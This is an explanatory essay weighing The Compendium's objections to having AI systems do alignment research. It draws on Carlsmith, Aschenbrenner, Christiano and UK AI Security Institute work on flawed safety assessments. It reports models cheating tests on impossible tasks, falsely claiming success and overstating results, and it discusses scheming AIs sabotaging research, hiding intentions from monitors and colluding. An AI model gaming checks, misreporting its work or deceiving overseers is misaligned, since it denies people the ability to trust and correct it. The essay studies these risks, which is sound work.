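# The Compendium's case against relying on AI to solve alignment

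## The Compendium and the plan it opposes

*The Compendium* is a long online document about the risk that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi published it in late 2024 for readers with no prior knowledge of AI. One plan it criticizes is to have AI systems do much of the research that would make more powerful AI systems safe. Leading AI companies have pursued versions of this plan. The authors think nobody can count on it, and they want public institutions to stop the race to build these more powerful systems.

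Two organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, are behind much of this work. Conjecture is an AI safety company that Leahy founded and, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, led as chief executive until 2026. The notes to a March 2025 podcast episode, *The Compendium* (2025), list Alfour as a Conjecture researcher. ControlAI is a nonprofit, founded by Miotti, that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. Its profile *Connor Leahy* lists Leahy as its current US Executive Director. Miotti worked with the scriptwriter Arthur Frost to turn the document's main points into a video, *What if AI just keeps getting smarter?* ControlAI also publishes *The Race to AGI*, a short web text that makes nearly the same argument in blunter language. It is a campaign text, and the five authors did not necessarily write it.

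*The Compendium* is what its authors call a "living document", and they have revised it since release. Soon after publication they agreed to correct the training cost given for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, because they had confused two sizes of the model. They also promised to reread the evidence behind a remark about deception by o1, a later OpenAI model. Several readers, mostly technical ones, said the chapter on extinction lacked detail, and the authors replied that they were working on it. A critic who quotes the 2024 text may therefore be criticizing a passage that has since changed.

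Leahy and colleagues argue in The Compendium that AI progress depends more on resources than on insight, and that no one has a theory of intelligence that could predict where it will stop. They therefore expect it to continue until an AI can do every task that a person can do on a computer, which they call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Since AI research is one of those tasks, an AGI could do capability research, which makes AI systems more powerful whether or not it makes them safer. They expect this to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. They think such systems would endanger humanity through indifference, much as people have driven other species extinct without wishing them harm.

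Alignment could prevent this. It means getting an AI system to pursue what the people responsible for it intend, even when they cannot check its work. Leahy and colleagues judge that technical work on alignment is not on track and that governance is too weak to stop the race. They end by discussing the companies' motives and calling on readers to help build better institutions.

### How AI is supposed to solve alignment

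The companies' plan starts from a concern, shared by its critics, that human feedback may not be enough to steer a superintelligent system. Developers steer today's models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the ones they rate well. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. A superintelligent system might do things they cannot follow. *AISN 14*, a 2023 issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, warned that it might also manipulate them into approving.

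Human researchers could look for a better method themselves, but they may not have much time. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, argued in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that learning to build superintelligence safely could take a huge amount of difficult work, and that this work will have to happen very fast if AI advances quickly. This is the appeal of automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the work and people direct or check it.

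Under this plan, developers first train an AI that is about as good at alignment research as a competent human researcher. They then test its skill and check it for hidden aims while it is not yet much cleverer than its examiners. If it passes, they run a great many copies at once, which provide far more research labour than the human field could. The copies work out how to align a somewhat more capable successor, which then helps to align the next one, and so on. People have to align an AI near their own level and get every handover right, but they never have to align a superintelligence directly.

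In his version of the plan, Carlsmith would start with research that experiments or formal methods can test, then use the results to help automate what he calls conceptual alignment research, which is harder to test in these ways. He thinks there is "a real shot" at doing this safely, though he finds several kinds of failure "unfortunately plausible".

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI gave the plan its best-known form in July 2023, when it announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to solve the problem of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI coined the name Superalignment for both the problem and the programme. The team aimed to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem, according to the introduction to the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

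The technical plan relied heavily on scalable oversight, a family of methods in which AI helps people supervise AI work they could not judge alone. The team also meant to automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside models. To check its tests, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether the tests detected them.

OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, not of what it bought later. *AISN 14* still called this the largest such commitment by any leading AI company or government. In May 2024, less than a year later, Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Sources told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that the company had never delivered the promised computing power (his 2024 article is listed in *'AI safety' tag*, a bibliography on Gwern Branwen's website). If the sources were right, OpenAI never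 tried the plan at the intended scale, so the team's end is weak evidence about whether the plan could work and better evidence about how reliably a company keeps such a promise when it has other uses for its chips.

### Aschenbrenner's defence

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked with the Superalignment team for a year. In June 2024 he defended the plan in *Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, his essay series on the approach of superintelligence.

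He agrees with Leahy's group about much of the problem. If an AI wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, a human rater would not know whether the code hid a security backdoor, so the rater's feedback could not train the AI to avoid one. He also thinks that long trial-and-error training could teach systems to lie or seek power because those strategies succeed, and to behave well only while people are watching. Researchers call this last possibility scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims from its overseers so that it can pursue them later.

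Aschenbrenner departs from OpenAI's 2023 wording in that he does not expect a distinct human-level stage, because AI abilities are uneven. By the time a system matches people on the last part of a researcher's job, it will already be far ahead of them on other parts. So the first system people have to align will be somewhat superhuman. He compares this to a smart high-school student supervising someone with a doctorate, and supervising true superintelligence to a first-grader doing the same.

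To cross that gap, he would combine several partial methods. Judging work is often easier than doing it. He needs months to write a paper but only a couple of hours to tell whether someone else's is any good, though catching fraud may take longer. An AI assistant can point a human reviewer to the one suspicious line in a million. Good behavior may also carry over from tasks that people can check to tasks that they can't. He and colleagues at OpenAI studied this by having a small model supervise a larger one, such as GPT-2 supervising GPT-4, and found that the method closed part of the performance gap between the two. He would also use tools for reading a model's internal states and its written reasoning, and he wants researchers to plant faults in models to test whether safety training removes them.

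He thinks scalable oversight should help a reviewer check a very long program. He is less hopeful about cases where the reviewer lacks the concepts altogether, for example if a model invented quantum physics and its reviewer knew only Newtonian physics.

The rest of the plan in *Situational Awareness* depends on whether people can trust the somewhat superhuman systems. If they can, they will have millions of automated researchers to put to work on the next generation, and companies should be willing to give that work a large fraction of their computing power. The transition from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI might take less than a year. Aschenbrenner asks "can you trust the AI systems?", since they would be reporting on alignment when nobody was sure that they were aligned. He also worries that alignment research may be harder to automate than capability research because its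 measures of success are less clear. He therefore wants a second line of defence, with computers cut off from outside networks, AI monitors, and limits on what models learn and how companies train them. In a footnote he calls muddling through "in some sense a terrible plan", and adds that there may be no other.

Aschenbrenner disagrees with Leahy's group less about the dangers than about how to respond. He thinks the technical problem is solvable and has argued against an AI pause, while they want the race to stop. They disagree partly because they define alignment differently. Aschenbrenner wants systems that follow instructions, tell the truth and obey the law, and he treats the choice of values as a separate question. Leahy and his colleagues include that choice in alignment. In their alignment chapter, they ask how to discover what people want, how to reconcile cultures and countries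 that want different things, and how to foresee the consequences of acting on the answer. That is a much larger problem, and its difficulty does not by itself make Aschenbrenner's narrower goal unachievable.

### The plan after the team

Work on the idea continued after OpenAI's team ended. Leike moved to Anthropic within the month and announced that his new group would work on scalable oversight and automated alignment research, among other things. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, lists one team at Google DeepMind for automated alignment research and another for "amplified oversight". In its published approach, Google DeepMind treats powerful AI by 2030 as plausible and plans to use AI to help human overseers with sufficiently powerful systems. This shows what the companies have staffed and prepared for, but not how much of the final judgement on a new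 model's safety they would leave to AI.

Researchers inside the companies do not regard the problem as solved either. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic first wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* for his colleagues there. He considers most current language models "pretty well aligned", with some issues, but still calls alignment hard and unsolved. His judgement of current models is encouraging for the plan's first step, which needs a trustworthy system not far beyond today's, but it gives much less support to the later handovers.

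The most recent testimony comes from a November 2026 interview with Paul Christiano, who invented RLHF while leading alignment at OpenAI and has recently joined its board. He spoke as a private citizen, and his views are not OpenAI policy. In the summary of the interview in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He describes the plan as a hope that AIs will find the solution during the intelligence explosion, the period when AIs doing AI research build better AIs, which then speed up the research. He also sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year. He wants the companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

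### The argument in four premises

The four premises below are a reconstruction of points that Leahy and colleagues make in different places, arranged in order. They use ControlAI's wording where it is more to the point.

1. **Alignment is very hard.** Leahy and colleagues place it among "the most difficult problems that humanity has ever tackled" and call for "Nobel-prize-level breakthroughs". ControlAI expects it to take decades of research and trillions in investment.

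2. **People cannot check AI's research fast enough.** In the 2024 text the authors wrote that "even automated research runs into a bottleneck of human comprehension and supervision", and they pictured preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins.

3. **Nobody may presume that the AI researchers will be trustworthy, or that they will arrive early enough.** The point about trust is partly an inference. The plan needs an aligned AI before it can produce alignment, and Leahy and colleagues write on their landing page that "no one knows how to keep control of these AIs". ControlAI complains that existing work "passes the buck to future AIs". On timing, the 2024 text has AGI speeding everything up, "forcing us to solve alignment much faster than in a pre-AGI world".

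4. **Private companies have no authority to take this risk for everyone.** At present they largely set their own limits through company safety frameworks, which are policies that tie safety measures to capability thresholds; Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example. ControlAI describes the people racing towards AGI as "a tiny minority putting everyone at risk" and asks for "institutions with the authority to regulate frontier AI research", a demand that its policy plan *A Narrow Path* develops. Leahy and colleagues ask for global governance "mature enough to develop technology conscientiously and justly".

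The Compendium concludes that the plan cannot replace public oversight of frontier AI or a halt, meaning an enforced national or international stop to the development of more powerful systems. This conclusion depends heavily on the fourth premise. A company could accept that alignment is hard, that checking is slow and that its AI researchers might deceive it, and still reply, as Aschenbrenner nearly does, that every other course is worse. Better alignment research would not settle whether the company has the authority to make that judgment.

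## Whether people can check alignment research done by AI

The second premise is that even if AI systems produced alignment research much faster than people do, someone would still have to check whether it was right. Leahy and his colleagues compare this to preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins. They concede that reviewing might be quicker than doing the research, but say that checking any single breakthrough would take "years and years of effort and verification". They already suspect that too little time is left to solve alignment, and unchecked breakthroughs would not change that.

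The analogy combines two difficulties. A million researchers write more than anyone can read, and a preschooler could not understand even one of Einstein's papers. More reviewers or good AI assistants could help with the volume, but they would help less with the gap in understanding, since a thousand preschoolers understand relativity no better than one does.

Scalable oversight is meant to narrow that gap, but The Compendium dismisses it as "whack-a-mole", in which developers notice a fault, train it away and wait for the next one. The Compendium argues that this teaches a system not to show bad behaviour without removing its cause, which encourages developers to obscure problems instead of solving them.

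### Replies from readers

Responding to the document's announcement on an online forum, one reader doubted that the gap would grow so large in a single step. They expected something more like smart scientists reviewing the work of somewhat smarter ones. The smarter team would have to reveal all its thinking as it worked, and testers would watch how it behaved in a very large range of extreme situations.

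This is a fair objection to the picture of preschoolers, at least for the early stages of the plan. It is weaker against the bottleneck. Small steps make each review easier, but they also mean more reviews, and a mistake in one can carry over into the next. The exposed reasoning also has to stay honest. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which penalizing a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning hid its cheating without removing it. That result supports the whack-a-mole charge against one way of using oversight, and it gives developers a reason not to train against the written reasoning.

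Another reader agreed that human comprehension would be a bottleneck, but thought scalable oversight was too broad a set of strategies to dismiss as patching. The techniques support this view. People can break a hard judgement into smaller ones, have two AIs debate a question in front of a human judge, or train AIs to imitate careful human reviewers and then run them for much longer than a person could work. These are ways of finding faults, and the criticism applies only if a developer uses the findings to suppress symptoms rather than to look for causes.

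The same reader suggested asking an AI about its latent knowledge, meaning what it has worked out internally but may not report. The reader was responding to the authors' worry about foreseeing the consequences of human actions, but a reviewer could equally use a tool for this to ask where a proof or an experiment goes wrong. No such tool yet works well enough to settle the matter, and Carlsmith counts the 2021 work that developed the idea among the kinds of research that are hardest to check.

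The readers also argued about whether training away bad behaviour works beyond the cases that developers train on. One reader had co-written one of three new papers which found that the safety training of chat models carried over poorly to agents built from them. A model that refused to explain how to do something harmful might do it when given the tools. Someone replied that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had still refused in 85% of cases, and that the failures might come from models not foreseeing consequences. Those models are now several generations old, but the exchange is still useful because it shows that experiments can test the whack-a-mole charge. The early results varied considerably between models.

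### Judging the work or judging how it was made

Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the research itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whoever or whatever produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow the physics, or can look into the professors' reputations and the peer review. Most real judgements use both. For example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob is unlikely to be able to invent a story that good. The same alibi would be very weak evidence if Bob were a superintelligence, because a superintelligence could invent such a story.

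When people review a colleague's research, they usually have good reason to think the colleague is trying to do honest work, and they may rely on this more than they notice. They may lack such a reason with an AI, and then they have to examine its output more closely than they would a colleague's.

Carlsmith sees two ways to get evidence about the process. One is to study how an AI's behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. For example, if people can mark physics problems at levels one and two but not three, they can train an AI on level one, test it on level two, and use the result to judge how far to trust it on level three. The other is to look inside the model for signs of what it is trying to do. A scheming AI could defeat the behavioural method by deliberately manipulating the evidence, so Carlsmith first considers what can go wrong without scheming.

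Carlsmith is cautious about how much scalable oversight can do. A giant team of average workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, would probably fail to evaluate new string theory, even if someone split the task into pieces and let AIs debate the hard parts. The workers would be in a position close to that of the preschoolers. But Carlsmith wants to use these methods on research at the level of the best human experts, which he thinks is substantially easier than using them on arbitrarily superhuman work.

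How hard the checking is also depends on the research. Carlsmith sorts it into three kinds:

- **"Number-go-up" work** has a crisp measure of success, such as how well a model predicts text. Much capability research is like this.
- **Normal science** has no single score, but experiments and mathematics keep correcting it. Carlsmith puts a lot of alignment research here, for instance a study which found that models trained to write insecure code became misaligned in other ways.
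- **Conceptual research** has neither experiments nor formal proof to settle it at the time when people need an answer. Reviewers can only think and argue. Philosophy and futurism are his standard examples, and in alignment he includes threat models, overall strategies and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

People have a good record of judging normal science but a much weaker one in conceptual fields, where experts keep disagreeing for a very long time. Carlsmith therefore expects empirical and formally checkable work to be easier to automate. Researchers can also inspect and alter AI models and repeat tests at computer speed, which gives experiments on these models an advantage over much of biology or neuroscience.

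He would then have the automated empirical researchers work on the checking problem. They could withhold recent string theory results from a model's training data and test whether physicists from other specialities could reach the same results with the model's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which forms of AI assistance help people find them.

This answers the bottleneck better than hoping reviewers will keep up, because it offers a way to measure whether they do. But it has a gap at the point that matters most for safety. Carlsmith accepts that even the first trustworthy AI researcher needs a safety case, and that writing one is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many experimental results into an accurate estimate of risk. He is "cautiously optimistic" that people can do this without major conceptual advances.

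Mistakes are also more serious in alignment research than in capability research. Engineers can retry a failed training run, but they may not get a second attempt after relying on a flawed safety case. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* added that capability research has objective measures, such as revenue and later the output of chips and electricity, while alignment research depends on human judgement that may be faulty. The commenter concluded that alignment research may be inherently harder to automate, however much effort goes into it.

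### Convincing but wrong safety assessments

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examine in detail what could go wrong at this point. They assume that the AIs doing the research are not scheming and do find plausible solutions. They argue that people following the plan could still deploy a dangerously misaligned system in the sincere belief that it is safe.

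In their version of the plan, the research on each successor model ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the successor is not scheming. Developers deploy the successor if the estimate is high enough, so the plan's safety depends on the estimate being accurate.

Producing it requires what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. These have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. One is deciding what a test result means. Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm just to see what it does, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests, probes of the model's internals and experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge how much the results reveal about the real system. Another is combining many uncertain results into one estimate.

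Human scientists have also accepted ideas without good evidence. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Physicists corrected the error through later experiments and theory. Alignment researchers may not discover a similar error in time, because deploying the misaligned system could be the experiment that exposes it.

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to find than human ones. Training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, revealing to the model being studied that it is in a test. The volume of work puts reviewers under pressure to read quickly, and some arguments may eventually use concepts that no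 person can follow.

Training on approval seems the most serious of these, because more training could make the research look better by making its remaining errors harder for reviewers to see. Current models already give some grounds for concern. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time. In OpenAI's tests on such tasks, GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Developers caught these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, which they will seldom know about an open question in alignment.

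Results are hard to combine because their errors may not be independent. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. The papers look reassuring together, but if they all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory is wrong, they may all be wrong. Agents that share weights, training data and training methods are especially likely to share blind spots, and human reviewers also have biases in common.

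Studies can be much more likely to fail together if they share an assumption. In an example with invented numbers, three studies each support the claim that a model is safe, and each has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw. If the flaws are independent, all three studies fail once in 8,000 cases (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). If the 5% is instead the chance that an assumption they share is false, all three fail once in 20 cases, 400 times as often, and adding seven more studies with the same assumption would not reduce that risk. Even if the shared assumption has only a 1% chance of being false, and the rest of each study's 5% comes from separate flaws, all three fail about once in 100 cases, almost always because of the shared assumption.

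Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, also ask whether alignment techniques fail separately or together. Many safety researchers accept that no single technique guarantees safety and hope that several together will be enough. Combining techniques gives less protection if they tend to fail together.

Scalable oversight does not yet solve this problem, according to Bowkis and colleagues. Breaking an assessment into smaller questions helps if those questions are easier, but some will still need difficult judgement, such as how far an experiment on one model applies to another. Someone must then combine the answers. This can be simple in a debate between AIs, because the debaters break a claim into a chain of deductive steps and the judge may need to examine only one of them. It is harder in a safety assessment, which combines probabilities whose errors depend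 on one another in ways that nobody fully knows. People could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, but then they would have to trust its choice.

Their paper describes a way for the plan to fail but doesn't estimate how likely that is. Much of the argument also applies to safety assessments that people write without AI, but it does change the second premise. Leahy and his colleagues mostly fear that checking will be slow, while Bowkis and colleagues describe reviewers who finish on time and wrongly approve the work. A company in a hurry could avoid the delay by accepting a greater risk of wrongly approving the work.

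### Checking results instead of arguments

People could save time by letting AI invent alignment methods and checking only how the resulting systems perform in tests. An earlier essay, *Automation collapse*, argues against relying on this shortcut. People who judge a method by its test results need a reason to believe that the tests would catch an unsafe system, and that reason has to cover the AI researcher, the environment it works in and the tests themselves. Once they have such a reason, they have in effect designed their own alignment scheme and let AI fill in the details, which is the collapse the title refers to.

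Automation could still make such a scheme much faster to carry out. The essay argues only that the scheme deserves the same scrutiny as a method written by people, and that even if it is tested, someone must still explain why it should work. The essay also advises looking for a version with less automation. If people define more of the structure and give the AI less freedom, they can use weaker models, which are easier to contain, and the whole scheme is easier to analyse.

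The alternative is for people to check the AI's reasoning about its methods and experiments. That avoids the collapse but brings back the bottleneck, since people then have to understand the reasoning. One commenter on the essay pointed out that they would also need grounds for treating a person's acceptance of an argument as evidence that it is sound, and that these grounds are less obvious when the argument is unlike anything people have judged before. This is the best support for the second premise outside The Compendium. It allows a great deal of useful automation, but people would still need to understand why the result is safe.

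### Tests of AI as a researcher

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents do research when nobody gives them a score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, they gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 in model credits, separate computing credits, and web access. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

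The agents did all the engineering without human help. Their papers scored two and one out of six, and the graders were confident in rejecting both. The agents proposed directions similar to those of the human researchers but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

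Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, set a narrower task in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a summary by Owen and Bye (2026), describes the task: agents had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The human technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could use thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to run experiments. In the full report, which has the same title, Owen (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the technique, did better but did not fully solve the task.

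Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), a November news report, describes a newer test with a similar outcome. All five models fell below the target on 25 machine-learning challenges in which agents had 12 hours to design their own experiments and measures of success.

These results count against handing alignment research over to AI today, but they are weaker evidence for the second premise than they may seem, because they measure whether AI can do research rather than whether people can check it. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the graders recognized bad papers as bad. AI reviewers had already raised many of the same complaints, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. The success of this checking is mildly encouraging for scalable oversight.

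But the graders had advantages that a reviewer of new alignment research would lack. They had spent months on the same question and already had their own answer. They also knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. Even so, the grading took days and required experts on the exact question, which is why Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. This suggests that careful checking takes a lot of expert time even when the work is poor and the reviewer knows the answer. Epoch AI had a similar advantage because it could compare the models' claims with a measured gain. Reviewers may have no such measurement to compare with an exaggerated write-up on whether a new system has hidden aims.

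Agents have done better on the parts of alignment research that can be scored. Kirgis and colleagues list a 2026 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which teams of agents studied how to use a weaker model to train a stronger one, and got better results than a limited human comparison. This fits Carlsmith's expectation that measurable work will be automated first. But people had chosen the measure, which was how much of the performance gap between the two models a method closed. Bowkis and colleagues warn that once agents devise such measures, a flaw in one will affect all the research that uses it.

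The low scores may not last long. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reports rapid improvement in the abilities that matter for AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Better agents would weaken the objection that AI can't do the research, but their work would be harder to check because their mistakes would be less obvious than those in the two rejected papers.

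Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments to test directly whether people can check AI's research. In one, a team instructs an agent to hide errors in a body of research, and a second team tries to find them with AI help. In another, non-experts use AI to work on problems that experts have already solved but the model has not seen, so the organizers know the right answers. If reviewers kept catching the errors as the agents improved, that would be good evidence against the bottleneck.

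## Whether AI researchers would be trustworthy and early enough

How much people would have to trust AI researchers depends on the size of the problem they hand over. Leahy and colleagues think alignment is an enormous problem, one that will cost billions of dollars, perhaps trillions, and require advances in subjects that science has struggled to explain.

The Compendium's estimate is high partly because the authors count choosing values as part of alignment. Cultures, religions and countries disagree about immigration, the role of the state and morality itself, and the authors see little scientific progress on reconciling them. They also say that foreseeing the consequences of any choice would require better science in every technical field. If the search for values fails, they expect AI systems to "ardently defend a shadow of what we actually care about".

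Alfour explained the difficulty in a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, Clearer Thinking's *Is AI going to ruin everything?* (2025). After long introspection, a person might write ten pages about their own values, but they would not let a language model run their life based on them. Doing the same for a whole population would require ways to measure values and combine contradictory ones, as well as plans that still work when the planners are wrong. Alfour thinks alignment is not yet a science, because researchers have no shared vocabulary and no objective way to measure their progress.

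*How hard a problem is alignment?* gives a much lower estimate. It compares problems by the person-years of effort they took, and puts AI safety above making steam engines safe but probably below the Apollo programme. Its rough guess is that the field has done 10–20% of the work, helped by the nature of language models, which makes some older worries less pressing. Yet it concludes that the work is not on track to finish in time, and its author is not comfortable with letting an AGI align itself unsupervised. Both estimates are largely judgement. But the worry about trust and timing does not depend on the Compendium's estimate in the trillions, because someone who expects a much smaller problem shares it.

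### Aligning an AI to a constitution

One reader of the 2024 text tentatively suggested that the values problem might be avoidable if developers aligned an AI to a constitution with rules for settling value conflicts. The AI would follow those rules whoever was using it. The constitution could also say how people may amend it, so that it changes as their values do. Countries already work roughly like this, in that citizens who disagree about religion can still accept the same courts.

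Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, has a related aim. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he describes his research as building machines that obey faithfully and have good values but do not "legislate from the bench", a phrase for judges who make new law instead of applying existing law.

Greenberg asked Alfour about giving an AI a long list of principles to follow. Alfour replied that the principles would contradict one another and that nobody could specify the right outcome when they did. Even "do no harm" fails as a rule, because buying something keeps it from a person who may have needed it more, and going for a walk may mean stepping on ants. Following the rule then requires measuring harms, and the rule doesn't explain how. Alfour would not trust a government that got one attempt at writing its constitution and then had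 to follow it, and he sees an AI's principles the same way.

When Greenberg objected that AI companies revise their systems all the time, Alfour agreed that revision would help, but said the companies want to automate AI research and build superintelligence as fast as possible, which would end the revising. He said that developing AI very gradually under an international agreement could work, if agents had to prove safe on short tasks and at small scale before anyone let them run for longer. Part of his case that alignment is difficult is therefore an objection to the pace of development.

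His criticism is strongest against an AI with something like the power of a government. An AI that only does research needs a much shorter constitution, requiring it to report its results honestly, keep to the task and stop when told to. People who disagree about immigration can agree on all of those rules. The reader's reply therefore removes much of the problem of reconciling values for the first step of the companies' plan, but it leaves open whether the AI will follow the constitution when its overseers can't check.

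### Whether the first AI researcher must already be aligned

The Compendium argues that the plan is circular because developers want AI researchers to discover how to make AI trustworthy, but can't rely on those discoveries until they trust the AI researchers.

The usual reply is that trust comes in degrees. Carlsmith gave a version of it in a talk at Anthropic in April 2025, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*. He borrows Jan Leike's idea of an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do alignment research at the level of top human experts. People who had one would not have to hand everything over to it. Carlsmith compares it to having emulations of your favourite alignment researchers, whose work you might still want to check, and he allows that people may trust the AI less than they would trust those researchers.

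He also argues that this path is at least as good as relying on people alone. If enough human work could align a superintelligence, human-level AIs can do more of that work, and people have to build only the first of them without AI help. If no amount of such work would be enough, both paths fail. The remaining options would be to never build superintelligence or to find another kind of better researcher, such as emulated human brains.

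This answers the strict form of the charge. A hospital can let a new doctor treat patients under supervision without first deciding whether that doctor should run the hospital. A modestly capable AI can do less damage than a superintelligence, and its examiners can follow more of its work and repeat a test thousands of times.

An AI may need more testing than a person of the same ability. One critic of the 2024 text pointed out that states already tolerate generals who could overthrow them, even though nobody can read or edit a general's mind. Another reader replied that a coup requires many people to cooperate, and that cooperation would be much easier for a million copies of one model with nearly the same values. The copies would probably share any hidden faults too.

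Even an AI that is not superhuman could also be scheming. Carlsmith calls scheming an especially worrying way for the plan to fail, because the AI might hold back research it knows how to do or sabotage the research it hands in.

### Christiano and Alfour on supervision

In a written exchange in December 2022, almost two years before The Compendium appeared, Paul Christiano and Alfour discussed whether supervision could keep up. Christiano described a simple scheme in which one model both plans and supervises. As a planner, it proposes actions and earns a reward when people, with AI help, judge the likely consequences to be good. As a supervisor, it answers people's questions about those plans and earns a reward when they judge its answers accurate. Both roles use the same network and experience, so the supervisor should be able to report anything relevant that the planner has worked out.

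Alfour described a case where this goes wrong. Suppose that people and the supervisor can judge plans up to a day ahead, and the planner learns to avoid plans that turn out badly within a day. The planner then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes something that will turn out badly much later, and the people and the supervisor approve it. Christiano asked how the planner had gained this foresight, and expected the supervisor to gain it the same way, whatever that was. Alfour suggested that the planner might learn by trying things in the real world, and Christiano replied that the supervisor would see the results of those trials too.

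Alfour then raised a different worry, that the planner might store notes on the internet, come to depend on outside tools, or write a successor and misjudge how well aligned it was. People would then need to supervise something larger than the model they had trained. Christiano accepted that a model working with outside tools could, in principle, end up disempowering everyone without any internal sign of such an aim. But he called the general argument a kind of buck-passing. If the first AI is hard to align only because it will build a second one that is hard to align, someone still has to explain why the second one is hard to align.

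ControlAI makes nearly the same complaint as Christiano, but against the companies, which it accuses of passing the buck to future AIs. Christiano is right that the plan is not impossible just because an AI would have to align its successor, and ControlAI is right that the plan leaves its hardest steps to systems that do not exist yet.

The two also disagreed about how much tests could reveal. Christiano thought it more likely than not that researchers could study deceptive models in the laboratory before such models became dangerous. They could give an AI a deliberately weak overseer and see whether it behaved well until it could overpower that overseer. Alfour doubted that companies would take such a result seriously, since they could say it came from a toy setting rather than their product. Christiano also noted that language models learn from human writing and human ratings, so they may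 behave well around weak overseers because they have learned what human overseers want. The laboratory test would then miss a failure that appeared only once the models surpassed human level. That is a problem for the reply about a modest, well-tested AI, because passing the tests is weakest as evidence about the successors it is supposed to help build.

### Which kind of research speeds up first

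Alfour also told Christiano that he did not know how to get an AI to do alignment research before it became dangerous. An AI that can do alignment research can probably do capability research too, and success in capability research is usually easier to measure. Developers may therefore be able to automate capability research earlier and more fully. The 2024 text describes a system about as smart as humanity that might then pass every human scientific frontier within weeks or months.

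Christiano answered that with machine learning "both sides of the ledger are faster, both the problem and the solution". He argued that if AIs spend a tenth of their time on alignment, their training will make them good at alignment too. That depends on companies giving them alignment work. Christiano predicted that 5–50% of investment would go to alignment, while Alfour expected 1–5% and doubted that funders could tell which research was useful.

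Carlsmith describes a race between two feedback loops. In one, AIs help build more capable AIs. In the other, they help with safety, which for him includes alignment research, risk evaluation, and improving coordination and governance. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or restrain it. He thinks refusing to automate alignment research would usually make the problem worse, because safety falls further behind if AI speeds up capability research while safety depends on "the slow human".

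Suppose, for illustration, that building the next generation of AI and learning how to make it safe would each take people a year. AI then makes capability research four times as fast, so the new system is ready in three months. If people still do the safety work alone, the company has to wait another nine months before it can use the system safely. If AI makes safety work twice as fast, the wait falls by two-thirds, to three months, but the plan still fails if the company will not wait that long. Leahy's group and Carlsmith could both accept this arithmetic but would disagree about whether anyone can rely on the company to wait.

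The gap between the speed of capability research and that of alignment research may be smaller than the Compendium's argument about timing suggests. Carlsmith points out that capability research takes good judgement about which expensive experiments to run, as well as work to improve measurable scores, and that AIs that cheat or flatter can mislead capability researchers too. But alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of good work, so developers may lack the training data to automate it well.

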